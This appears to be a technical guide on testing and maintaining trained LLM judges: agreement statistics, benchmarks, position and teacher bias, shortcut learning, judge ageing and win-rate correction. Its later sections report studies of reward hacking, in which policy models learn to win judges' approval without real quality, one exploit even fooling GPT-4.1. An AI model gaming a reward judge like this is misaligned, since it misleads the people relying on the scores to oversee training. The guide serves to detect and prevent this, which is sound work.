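It is a strong assumption that a trained judge's errors are independent of errors in the held-out labels. If the same raters labelled the training and held-out pairs, and they tended to miss errors in long answers, the judge may have learned to miss them too. A judge that is right on 90% of pairs, tested against labels that are also 90% correct, would score 100% if its errors fell on exactly the mislabelled pairs and 80% if none of them did. A high score can therefore mean that the judge has learned the raters' mistakes.

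Rereading the pairs where the judge disagrees with the label will reveal some bad labels, but correcting those alone can only raise the judge's score. Whoever rereads them should also check a random sample of the pairs where the judge and the label agree, without knowing which group each pair came from.

### Human agreement as a reference point

If two raters each match the correct label 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of pairs. This is close to the 81% agreement between human experts that Zheng and colleagues found on MT-Bench. A judge that agrees with a rater about 82% of the time is therefore doing roughly as well as a second rater of the same quality.

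A judge can still agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other. One that always gave the correct label would agree with each of these raters 90% of the time. This is how GPT-4 could reach 85% agreement with the MT-Bench experts, and that figure doesn't show that it judged better than they did on any particular pair.

The comparison is fair only if it uses the same pairs and the same treatment of ties, and if the raters don't see the judge's verdicts. DeShong and colleagues propose keeping a judge if its agreement with experts is statistically indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other. They haven't carried out this step in their own study. With 20 pairs, the rule would also accept almost any judge, because the intervals are so wide. A better test requires evidence that the judge isn't worse than a person by more than a fixed amount.

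### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test for whether a judge is good enough. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. The people and the judge label the same items independently.
2. The developer sets one person aside. For each item, the developer calculates how well the judge's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and how well the absent person's label matches them.
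3. The judge gets a point if its match is at least as good as the person's, and the person gets a point if theirs is at least as good as the judge's. A tie gives a point to both. The shares of items on which they score are ρ_judge and ρ_person.
4. A paired t-test checks whether ρ_judge is greater than ρ_person − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
5. The developer repeats this for every person and adjusts the results for the number of tests, using the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure.
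6. The judge passes if it beats at least half the people.

Suppose the judge matches the other raters better than Anna does on 12 of 100 pairs, Anna matches them better on 18, and the two tie on 70. Then ρ_judge is 0.82 and ρ_person is 0.88. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. If Anna is an expert, ρ_judge has to be significantly above 0.68, and it is (p ≈ 0.006). If she is a crowd worker, the threshold is 0.78, and the judge fails (p ≈ 0.23).

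The same verdicts can therefore pass against an expert and fail against a crowd worker. The larger allowance for experts reflects their cost, but it also makes the test more lenient in the fields where mistakes may matter most. A developer should choose ε before seeing the results and report it.

None of the six 2024 models that Calderon and colleagues tried passed the test on MT-Bench with a plain prompt, even though GPT-4o matched the experts' majority label 68% of the time. Each of the three experts had labelled only about 82 items, and each item had about two labels, so the test had little data.

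The test also suits datasets in which the same few people label every item, which is rare for crowdsourced preferences. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, makes a second set by replacing one of them with the judge's label, and compares agreement within the two sets using Krippendorff's alpha. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if it adds less than 10% to the human disagreement in at least 95% of the resamples. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so alpha for the set that includes the judge can fall to about 0.34.

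In simulations with 100 items, this test accepted 88% of the judges that were better than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of the better ones. Omar and colleagues also applied it to an image-labelling dataset with known correct answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, as did none of the 36 less accurate combinations.

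In tests on 20 datasets, 18 general models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, passed in 71 of 201 cases with step-by-step prompts and in 95 with the best prompt for each case. So current models can often replace a rater, but this depends heavily on the task. All the models passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness.

Preference data is difficult for any test of this kind because raters often agree so little that a judge has almost nothing to match. In most of the datasets where people compared generated outputs, alpha among the human raters was below 0.2, and on one set of preferences about synthetic speech it was 0.01. A random judge can start to pass when alpha drops below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. If it is lower, the developer should first improve the labelling instructions or the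 choice of raters.

A pass also hides differences between groups of raters. In another simulation, a judge that followed only the larger of two groups passed easily. If both groups matter, the developer can run the test separately on each group's labels.

### What the public benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks are useful as the differently built pairs in the fourth check. Each one covers a different part of judging.

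| Benchmark | Contents | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 cases, most with one good answer and three worse ones | Facts, instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic |
| JudgeBench | 620 pairs of a right and a wrong answer from the same model | Recognising a correct answer to a hard question |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, each with three better and three worse answers in different styles | Noticing small errors and ignoring style |
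| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs with human preferences | Matching the choices of ordinary users |
| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each | Picking out correct answers to checkable questions |

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new questions collected from people because many older benchmarks reuse questions from tests of chat models. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, compared benchmark scores with the quality of models trained with each reward model. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse models. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores track results in later use. A developer who wants a judge to supply rewards should therefore give the first RewardBench little weight.

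*Skill-RM* (June 2026) gives recent scores on three of these benchmarks. Its method packages evaluation criteria as a skill that a language model follows while judging.

| Judge | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM, Qwen3.5-27B | Model with an evaluation skill | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar reward model | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero, 8B | Trained judge | 73.4 | 83.7 | 72.0 |
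| RM-R1, 32B | Trained judge | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| Rubric-RM, 8B, five votes | Trained judge | 67.3 | 80.6 | 44.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 64.7 | 74.5 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o | General model | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |

The two 8-billion-parameter judges near the top of the table beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on every benchmark, but beating these 2024 models no longer means much. In Subramanian's November 2026 tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on JudgeBench. The ranking also changes between benchmarks. RM-R1 has the best RM-Bench score of the three trained judges but is 16 points behind TIR-Judge-Zero on JudgeBench.

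Scores from different papers often aren't comparable, even on the same benchmark. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each RewardBench 2 case into three pairwise comparisons, while *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) has the judge choose among all four answers and leaves out the cases with ties. Guessing scores 50% in the first setup and 25% in the second. A judge that gets each pairwise comparison right 80% of the time would rank the best answer above all three others in only 51% of cases, if its errors were independent. Papers also use different parts of JudgeBench: some use the 350 pairs from GPT-4o, others the 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others all 620. Rubric-RM's 44.4% on JudgeBench is also hard to interpret unless we know whether it is an average or a position-consistent accuracy.

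The safest approach is to run all three models through the same test program. Published scores can then help check that the program works, because a well-known judge should score close to its published result under the same rules.

### How trained judges compare with general models

DeepSeek-R1-70B, the best general model in the August 2026 comparison by Qian and colleagues, outscored all eight specialised judges on three of the four benchmarks. On RM-Bench, it scored 85.2%, compared with 79.8% for the best specialised judge. On the fourth benchmark, RewardBench, three specialised judges beat it by less than a point.

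Results are more mixed among small judges of the same size. Training for judging can clearly help, but some trained judges are no better than a prompted general model. CompassJudger2-7B beat the general model Qwen2.5-7B by 10 points on RewardBench and RM-Bench and by 6 on JudgeBench, while JudgeLRM-7B did slightly worse than the same Qwen model on three of the four benchmarks.

Most of the judges that Qian and colleagues tested in both orders also showed position bias. These are the JudgeBench results.

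| Judge | Type | Same choice in both orders | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | General | 68.9% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | General | 72.0% | 53.0% |
| Self-Taught-Eval-70B | Specialised | 70.5% | 47.7% |
| CompassJudger2-7B | Specialised | 75.2% | 49.7% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Specialised | 79.4% | 54.7% |
| JudgePanel, 14B | Specialised | 82.6% | 68.0% |

On the easier RewardBench pairs, the three older specialist judges chose the same response in both orders 90 to 94% of the time. A developer who tests only on easy pairs could conclude that order barely affects a judge's choices, then find that it changes them on a quarter of the hard pairs. The figures don't distinguish a consistent preference for one position from close calls where the order changes the choice.

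Qian and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to judge by writing out a discussion among several evaluators before giving a verdict. Training raised its accuracy from 86.2% to 91.3% on RewardBench and from 72.3% to 87.5% on RM-Bench. Fine-tuning on the labels alone reached 87.8% and 76.3%, so most of the gain came from the written discussions and the reinforcement learning that followed. They don't report the untrained model's scores on PPE or on JudgeBench, the benchmark where their judge has its largest lead over other judges.

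### Testing without human labels

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (December 2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues questioned whether human labels are a good enough standard. People disagree with each other, miss small errors in long answers and favor answers that match their own false beliefs. Feng and colleagues propose testing whether a judge contradicts itself, which requires no labels.

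The SAGE test has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts. The first measure is the share of pairs on which the two orders give conflicting verdicts. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. This second measure also detects circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Six different models wrote the answers in the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version.

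| Judge | Conflicting pairs, easy | Conflicting pairs, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Human raters | 14.5% | 33.2% |

On the hard version, five of six fine-tuned judges had fewer conflicts than their base models. Skywork-Critic-8B, for example, had a conflict rate of 44.0%, compared with 57.3% for its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The sixth judge, JudgeLRM-3B, had a higher rate than its base model, 75.7% compared with 68.7%.

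The critique is right that human labels contain errors, and a full run of the consistency test costs under $7 with an inexpensive model. But a judge that always picks the longer answer would never contradict itself, so the test can't replace labels. Feng and colleagues report that, among thirteen general models, judges with more contradictions also made more errors on RewardBench 2 (rank correlation 0.88 to 0.89). This relationship may not hold for judges trained with swap augmentation, which made Wang and Deng's judge much more consistent with almost no change in accuracy.

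The human figures are also weaker evidence of inconsistency than they look. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so a conflict may mean only that the two people had different tastes, whereas each model judged both orders itself.

Checking for circular preferences adds little if the developer already tests each pair in both orders. On the hard questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave verdicts that conflicted between the two orders for an average of 3.75 pairs per question. Fixing each conflict means changing at least one verdict, and removing all contradictions, including circular ones, took a minimum of 4.08 changes per question on average. Order conflicts therefore account for nearly all of its contradictions, as they do for most other models in the test.

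### Correcting a measured win rate

A judge that passes these checks still makes mistakes that distort its results. Suppose the developer uses it to compare systems X and Y on 1,000 questions, and the judge picks X 60% of the time. On labelled pairs, it agrees with people 85% of the time when they prefer X and 75% of the time when they prefer Y.

Let π be the true share of questions on which people prefer X. The judge picks X in 85% of those cases, and also in the 25% of the other cases where it is wrong:

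0.60 = 0.85π + 0.25(1 − π)

Solving this gives π = 0.35 / 0.60, or 58.3%. The general formula is

π = (w + s_Y − 1) / (s_X + s_Y − 1)

where w is the measured win rate for X, and s_X and s_Y are the judge's rates of agreement when people prefer X and Y. Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. It matters most when two systems are close. If people were evenly split, this judge would report a 55% win rate for X.

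The corrected figure is much less certain than the raw one. The raw 60% has an interval of about 3 points either way. If the two agreement rates come from 100 labelled pairs each, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives an interval of about 10 points either side of 58.3%, or roughly 48 to 69%. Because that interval includes 50%, the developer can't conclude that people prefer X.

Those 200 labels may be more useful on their own. If they come from a random sample of the same 1,000 questions, the share on which people preferred X is already an estimate of the win rate, with an interval of about 7 points. With a judge this weak, the correction makes sense mainly when the labels come from an earlier comparison or a deliberately balanced sample. Otherwise, it is better to start from the human result and use the judge to refine it. A method called PPI++ does this with

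human win rate on labelled pairs + λ × (judge's win rate on all pairs − judge's win rate on labelled pairs)

where λ is larger for a judge that tracks people more closely. In this example, it would bring the interval to just under 6 points.

The formula for π assumes that the judge has the same two agreement rates on the new comparison as on the labelled pairs. If s_Y were 70% instead of 75%, the corrected win rate would be 54.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where a similar assumption failed for a judge that graded two models' answers as correct or incorrect. On biology questions, Mistral Large's two accuracy rates added up to 1.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 1.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, where 1.00 is chance. Applying one model's rates to both produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The developer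 should therefore label some new pairs whenever one of the systems changes.

The judge also has to be clearly better than chance. The formula divides by s_X + s_Y − 1, which is 0.60 here. If it were 0.10, a one-point error in the measured win rate would change the corrected rate by ten points.

The formula also assumes that every question has a winner and that the human labels are right. Handling ties requires a version of the formula with more categories, or a rule such as counting each tie as half a win. Wrong labels are harder to deal with because they distort both agreement rates, so the corrected figure estimates what these particular raters would have said, including their mistakes.

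## How trained judges fail, and how to notice

A judge that has passed its tests can still fail in use, because the tests cover only certain prompts, answers and questions, and eventually someone changes one of them.

### Judges that can do only what they trained on

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) was an early warning about trained judges. It tested four judges from 2023, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two answers, Prometheus grades one answer at a time, and Auto-J does both. Each judge came within 7 points of GPT-4 or beat it on the test sets that the judges' developers had published. For example, JudgeLM scored 82.4% on its own test set, and GPT-4 scored 84.2%.

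Scores fell sharply when the judges had to do each other's tasks. Prometheus got only 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs right when it had to pick the better answer directly. Grading each answer separately and comparing the grades raised this to 54.2%. On the four adversarial sets in LLMBar, the trained judges all scored between 17% and 47%, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%.

The judges also tended to ignore new instructions. Huang and colleagues rewrote the prompts of Auto-J and Prometheus to ask specifically about factual errors or toxic content. The specific prompt gave slightly lower accuracy than the original in all eight comparisons. The exception was safety pairs, where a safety prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept replying in the format they had learned in training even when the new prompts told them to reason before the verdict.

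Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned each judge into a "task-specific classifier". To support this, they trained Vicuna-7B on JudgeLM's data twice, once to write its verdict as text and once with a new output layer that could only choose a class. They also trained DeBERTa, a text classifier about 20 times smaller. The three models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on JudgeLM's test set, and they agreed with each other much more than with GPT-4.

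This experiment shows that a small classifier can do well on JudgeLM's test set. The test didn't require the larger model's other abilities, so the result isn't evidence that the model lost them.

Later results support the finding about formats. JudgeLM did worse with reference answers in the prompt unless it had trained with them, and in 2026 Qian and colleagues found no consistent advantage for specialised judges. Training can also help on some subjects and hurt on others. On the easy version of the consistency test by Feng and colleagues, JudgeLRM-3B contradicted itself less often than its base model on maths (32% of pairs, down from 45%) but more often on factual questions (64%, up from 56%). M-Prometheus-3B, trained from the same base model, contradicted itself less often than that model in every category, and its overall rate was 25%, down from 53%. How narrow a judge is therefore seems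 to depend on how it was trained.

The claim about surface bias has held up less well. Huang and colleagues didn't run the judges' base models on LLMBar, so their results can't show that fine-tuning caused the low scores. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that untrained open judges also average below chance on the same kind of pairs. Llama-3-8B's score on such pairs improved greatly after fine-tuning on Park and colleagues' purpose-built pairs.

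Training a model to judge also doesn't always destroy its general ability. Yu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter RISE-Judge did about as well on benchmarks of knowledge, maths and conversation as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the ordinary chat version of the same base model. They credit the judge training with improving its general ability, but that is harder to establish because a base model of that size already has most of the knowledge these benchmarks test. Their judge is also much larger than the 2023 judges.

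A developer can test for narrowness with pairs that are already labelled. One way is to change the criterion so that the right verdict changes. In the example about months with 30 days, the short answer is correct and the long one is wrong. If the prompt asks for the longer answer and the judge still picks the short one, it is ignoring the new criterion. The developer should also reword the prompt in a way that leaves the right verdicts the same.

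A judge that will only see one prompt can fail these tests without harm. If the prompts will vary, the training rows need to include the variations. For unfamiliar cases, Huang and colleagues propose CascadedEval, which sends the judge's least confident verdicts to a stronger model. To estimate confidence, CascadedEval measures how widely the judge spreads its probability over possible next tokens, then subtracts the same measure for the base model so the score reflects what fine-tuning added.

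Sending GPT-4 the half of cases where JudgeLM was least confident raised the average over four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's own 78.9%. Sending a random half would have given about 74.3%, so choosing by confidence added roughly 3 points. The method can't catch errors that the judge makes confidently, and a judge that has learned a shortcut may be very confident.

### Shortcuts that the test set shares

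*Auditing Failure Attribution* (October 2026) shows how a fine-tuned judge can score almost 100% without learning its task. The judge's task in that paper is to find the step where an AI agent went wrong, rather than to judge preferences.

One of the benchmarks contains 311 logs of an agent playing a text game, each with 30 steps. Its makers planted an error in each log by adding an instruction at one step and then letting the run continue. As a side effect, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the faulty step in 310 of the 311 logs, so a rule that picks the last step with reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time.

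The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B twice each on these logs. All four judges scored between 99.7% and 100% on tasks not seen in training, while GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% without fine-tuning. They then had another model fill the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning. The error stayed where it was, so the right answer didn't change.

| Judge | Accuracy lost when the reasoning continued |
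|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 97.7 and 99.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 30.9 and 35.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 4.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5, untrained | 9.0 points |

The untrained models had less accuracy to lose, but that doesn't explain most of the difference. A simple classifier that reads each step separately, and so can't see where the reasoning stops, started at 100% accuracy and lost only 9 points. So the added text was somewhat confusing in itself, and the rest of the fine-tuned judges' loss came from relying on where the reasoning stopped.

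An ordinary held-out set would have missed this, because its logs have the same flaw as the training logs. Checking whether the judges now picked the new last step would have missed it too, since at most 8.4% of their answers moved there. The other wrong answers were various steps after the error. Measuring accuracy after an edit is therefore safer than looking only for the mistake one expects from the judge.

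This evidence comes from one benchmark, one way of planting errors and two model sizes. Preference pairs can have similar flaws, though, especially pairs built by spoiling a good answer. Three of the tests adapt easily:

- *Hide part of the input.* The developer trains a second judge on the two answers without the question. If it does nearly as well as the full judge, the labels reveal little about whether the judge can tell which answer fits the question.
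- *Change the suspected clue.* If spoiled answers tend to end abruptly, the developer can add a neutral closing sentence to them in the held-out pairs and measure accuracy again.
- *Score natural and planted errors separately.* On another benchmark in the same study, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one turn at a time each found 82 of 163 errors. The classifier was ahead on planted errors, 65.7% to 48.1%, but far behind on natural ones, 20.0% to 54.5%.

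The judges tied in the last example only because the benchmark contained about twice as many planted errors as natural ones. A developer whose held-out pairs mostly contain planted errors could choose the wrong judge for real answers.

If a test shows that the judge relies on a shortcut, the developer can change the training pairs so that the clue no longer predicts the label, then retrain. The study didn't test this fix, so the developer should run the same test on the new judge.

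### Tastes taken from the teacher

A judge can learn its teacher's preferences from the rationales as well as the labels. For example, if the teacher favours detailed answers with many citations, its rationales will praise them. When the training pairs include the teacher's own answers, which it tends to favour, the judge can learn to prefer answers that sound like the teacher's. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) call this *teacher preference bias* in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*.

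A Mistral-7B judge fine-tuned on GPT-4's labels and rationales was tested on MT-Bench pairs where GPT-4 had written one of the answers. The judge chose GPT-4's answer in 75.3% of these pairs, while people preferred it in 62.8%. Part of that gap may come from ties, which count against GPT-4 in these figures and which the judge had not learned to declare. The same Mistral model trained on GPT-3.5's labels is a better comparison, and it chose GPT-4's answer 66.5% of the time.

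They also used pairs from OffsetBias in which GPT-4 wrote the worse answer, with deliberate flaws, and another model wrote the better one.

| Mistral-7B trained on | MT-Bench accuracy | OffsetBias accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 57.1% | 32.2% |
| GPT-3.5's judgments | 69.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4's judgments | 70.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B's judgments | 71.5% | 36.0% |
| AGDe-Judge, with GPT-3.5 as assistant | 71.5% | 39.1% |
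| AGDe-Judge, with Qwen2.5-7B as assistant | 71.6% | 37.3% |

Training on GPT-4's judgments raised accuracy on MT-Bench by 13 points and lowered it on OffsetBias by 14. A developer who checked only MT-Bench would have seen a clear improvement. The low OffsetBias scores don't measure only a preference for GPT-4, because the flawed answers were also designed to look good.

Filtering out disputed labels didn't remove the bias. When Liu and colleagues kept only the pairs that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had labelled the same way, the judge trained on GPT-4's rationales still scored 18.0% on OffsetBias, compared with 23.0% for the judge trained on GPT-3.5's. Since the labels were identical, the difference must have come from the rationales.

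Their repair, AGDe-Judge, brings in a second model called the assistant, which should not share the teacher's preference:

1. The assistant judges the same pairs as the teacher. A small model then trains with DPO on a sample of the pairs where they agree, learning to write the preferred answers.
2. For each answer, the developer measures how much this training raised the log-probability that the small model gives to the answer. A pair stays in the data only if its preferred answer gained sufficiently more than the other.
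3. The assistant lists the severe flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's rationale around them.
4. The judge trains on the remaining pairs and the new rationales, using SFT.

With GPT-3.5 as assistant, the resulting judge chose GPT-4's answer in 68.7% of the MT-Bench pairs, down from 75.3%. Its OffsetBias accuracy more than doubled but stayed below chance. Rewriting the rationales alone raised OffsetBias accuracy to 33.5%, while filtering the pairs alone raised it to 27.4%.

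The filter is sensitive to its threshold. OffsetBias accuracy was 27.7% with a threshold of 0, 39.1% with 5 and 23.9% with 10. The scores for these thresholds come from the same benchmarks as the main results, so the chosen threshold may do less well on other data.

A different teacher may be enough for some developers. Training on Qwen2.5-7B's judgments alone nearly matched AGDe-Judge on MT-Bench and OffsetBias when Qwen was the assistant, though it did worse on votes from Chatbot Arena (56.5%, compared with 60.8% for AGDe-Judge). The safest choice is a teacher that wrote none of the answers the judge will train on or later compare.

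Developers can easily test any judge for this bias. For each model in a comparison, they calculate how often people prefer its answers and how often the judge does, using the same pairs and rule for ties. If the judge prefers the teacher's answers much more often than people do, but shows no such gap for other models of similar quality, it has probably inherited the teacher's preferences. Liu and colleagues tested only GPT-4 as the biased teacher, so the size of the effect with current models is unknown.

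### Judges get out of date

Even without a teacher's bias, a judge learns from the answers that existed when it was trained. Singh and colleagues measured what happens when newer models write the answers. They used two sets of questions with known solutions, DeepScaleR (40,000 hard maths problems) and MMLU-Pro (12,000 multiple-choice questions on many subjects).

Nine open models each answered every question 20 times. The four older or smaller models got 17 to 26% of the maths problems right, and the five newer or larger ones got 42 to 50%. The first group represents today's models and the second represents future models.

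Singh and colleagues trained three base models as judges with SFT, DPO and a combination of the two, each time using about 70,000 maths samples with judgments written by GPT-4o. They tested every judge on 2,500 new pairs, showing each pair in both orders. Every pair contains a right and a wrong answer from the same model. The older and newer answers were to the same questions.

Two measures of ageing use A(train, test), the position-consistent accuracy of a judge trained on one group of answers and tested on either the same group or the other.

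future-proofing = A(older, newer) − A(older, older)

gain from retraining = A(newer, newer) − A(older, newer)

These are the maths results on questions that were not in the training data.

| Judge | Trained on older, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 30.8% | 27.8% | |
| with SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | 42.2% |
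| with DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| with SFT and DPO | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B, untrained | 33.8% | 29.1% | |
| with SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| with DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% |
| with SFT and DPO | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B, untrained | 40.8% | 38.0% | |
| with SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | 47.7% |
| with DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| with SFT and DPO | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

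All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points, but the untrained models also did worse, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. The average drop was about 3.5 points in both cases, so the newer answers seem to be harder for any model to judge. Singh and colleagues take the trained judges' drop as evidence that these judges don't generalize to stronger models, but a drop in accuracy on a new model's answers is not enough to show that a judge's training is out of date.

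The gain from retraining is better evidence, because both judges are scored on the same newer answers. Retraining helped in all nine cases. The gains from SFT were small, 0.3 to 2.0 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 2 points. The gains from DPO and the combined objective were 4.0 to 7.6 points. Ministral-8B gained the most, with the combined objective, although the paper's discussion attributes the largest gain to Mistral-24B with DPO, which gained 4.4 points.

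On MMLU-Pro, the drops were at most 1.8 points and the gains from retraining were 1.3 to 4.4 points. Ageing may therefore matter less for knowledge questions than for long mathematical reasoning. Singh and colleagues didn't test pairs about style or helpfulness.

A retrained judge can usually replace the old one on older answers too. On maths, its accuracy on those answers ranged from 3.3 points below the old judge's to 2.1 points above it.

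They also tried an update that needs less compute, in which a judge trained on older answers makes one extra training pass over newer ones. They tested this only on maths and only with DPO.

| Base model | Old judge | Old judge with extra training | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

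All three columns show accuracy on newer answers. Singh and colleagues conclude that the extra training largely removes the advantage of a full retrain, but in these scores, taken from their own full results, the updated judges are still about 4 points behind the retrained ones. The extra training narrowed the gap between accuracy on older and newer answers, but for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, this was partly because accuracy on the older ones fell. The retrained judges made three passes over the newer answers and the updated judges only one, so a longer update might do better.

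Unfamiliar questions caused larger losses than unfamiliar answers. On maths, accuracy was lower on unseen questions than on the training questions in 17 of 18 cases, by as much as 10.2 points for Mistral-24B with the combined objective. The untrained models did about equally well on both sets, so training probably caused this gap. A judge can partly memorise which solutions are right for its training questions, which doesn't help it on new ones. The loss may be smaller on questions of taste, where there is less to memorise.

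### When a model trains against the judge

The answers change fastest when the judge's verdicts serve as rewards, because training keeps shifting the model's answers toward whatever the judge accepts. If the judge has a weakness, the model may learn to exploit it through *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without improving in the way the reward was meant to measure.

Liu and colleagues, a team at Meta and Yale separate from the AGDe-Judge team, studied this in March 2026. They trained judges with up to 14 billion parameters to imitate gpt-oss-120b, then used each judge to reward smaller chat models. They kept gpt-oss-120b itself out of the chat models' training and used it as a reference judge.

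Chat models trained with judges that gave only a score eventually earned nearly the highest possible reward, but their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

When chat models were trained with judges that reasoned before scoring, one model learned to win the judges' approval without producing outputs of matching quality. The researchers found this when they read the outputs. The reference judge's scores had kept rising, which made the training look successful. The model's approach also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On a creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this 8-billion-parameter model to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Models trained from two other starting points did not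 do as well on that benchmark.

The usual tests of the judges did little to predict what happened when models were trained against them. A 14-billion-parameter judge that used a scoring guide but no reasoning agreed with the reference judge about as well as an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did. Yet training against the first made the reference judge's scores collapse, while training against the second made them rise without reflecting quality. In a smaller experiment, a pairwise judge that agreed with the reference on 90.0% of pairs still led to severe reward hacking.

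A second judge may have the same weakness, so it is not a sufficient safeguard. Questions with checkable answers are more reliable. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used them to track two small models as they trained on school maths problems. The judges were prompted models that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The results below are for the smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, after 150 steps.

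| Judge used as reward | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | from 68% to 100% | from 33% to 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | from 57% to 91% | from 33% to 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | from 47% to 58% | from 33% to 33% |

Judges that were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones at the start were generally fooled less. But average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 points in any of the twelve combinations of judge and model that Wang tested. Directly rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the same training recipe could produce better results. For the smaller model, even this reward gave no clear gain.

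The accuracy of a model's answers during training can be misleading. Under the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger model's accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose 23 points in 50 steps. When it always chose the most likely next token, its accuracy changed by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error. Training had mostly made it more likely to give answers it already favoured. A developer should measure accuracy on new problems, using the same sampling settings each time.

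For tasks without checkable answers, people have to read some of the outputs. They should rate these without seeing the judge's scores, and the sample should include the outputs with the highest rewards, where exploited weaknesses in the judge are most likely to appear. If the reward keeps rising but human ratings don't, the developer should stop training and return to an earlier checkpoint.

The developer can then add pairs that rank an honest answer above an output that fooled the judge, and retrain the judge on them. Liu and colleagues suggest this kind of adversarial training, along with updating the criteria and combining several judges or prompts, but they didn't test whether these would be enough. They had tried rewriting the judge prompt to target the problem, but that failed.

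### A schedule for rechecking and retraining

No study has compared different schedules for checking a judge, but these results suggest that a check is more likely to find a problem when the models, questions or prompts are new than when many months have passed since training.

| When | What to check | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|
| Every batch of verdicts | Shares of unreadable replies, "A" verdicts and wins for the longer answer | A clear change from the usual values |
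| Any change to the prompt or software | 200 fixed pairs in both orders | Lower accuracy, or many changed verdicts |
| A new model enters the comparison | 200 to 400 newly labelled pairs with its answers | The judge loses more accuracy than its base model does |
| A new topic, language or set of questions | 200 labelled pairs of the new kind | Accuracy below the level required at launch |
| Every saved checkpoint of a model trained on the verdicts | Checkable questions and a human reading of outputs | The reward rises but quality does not |
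| Every three months | The best current general models, on the held-out pairs | One of them is more accurate at an acceptable price |

The batch check needs no labels and can run automatically. A change in these shares is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the judge has failed, because the answers themselves may have become longer or more alike.

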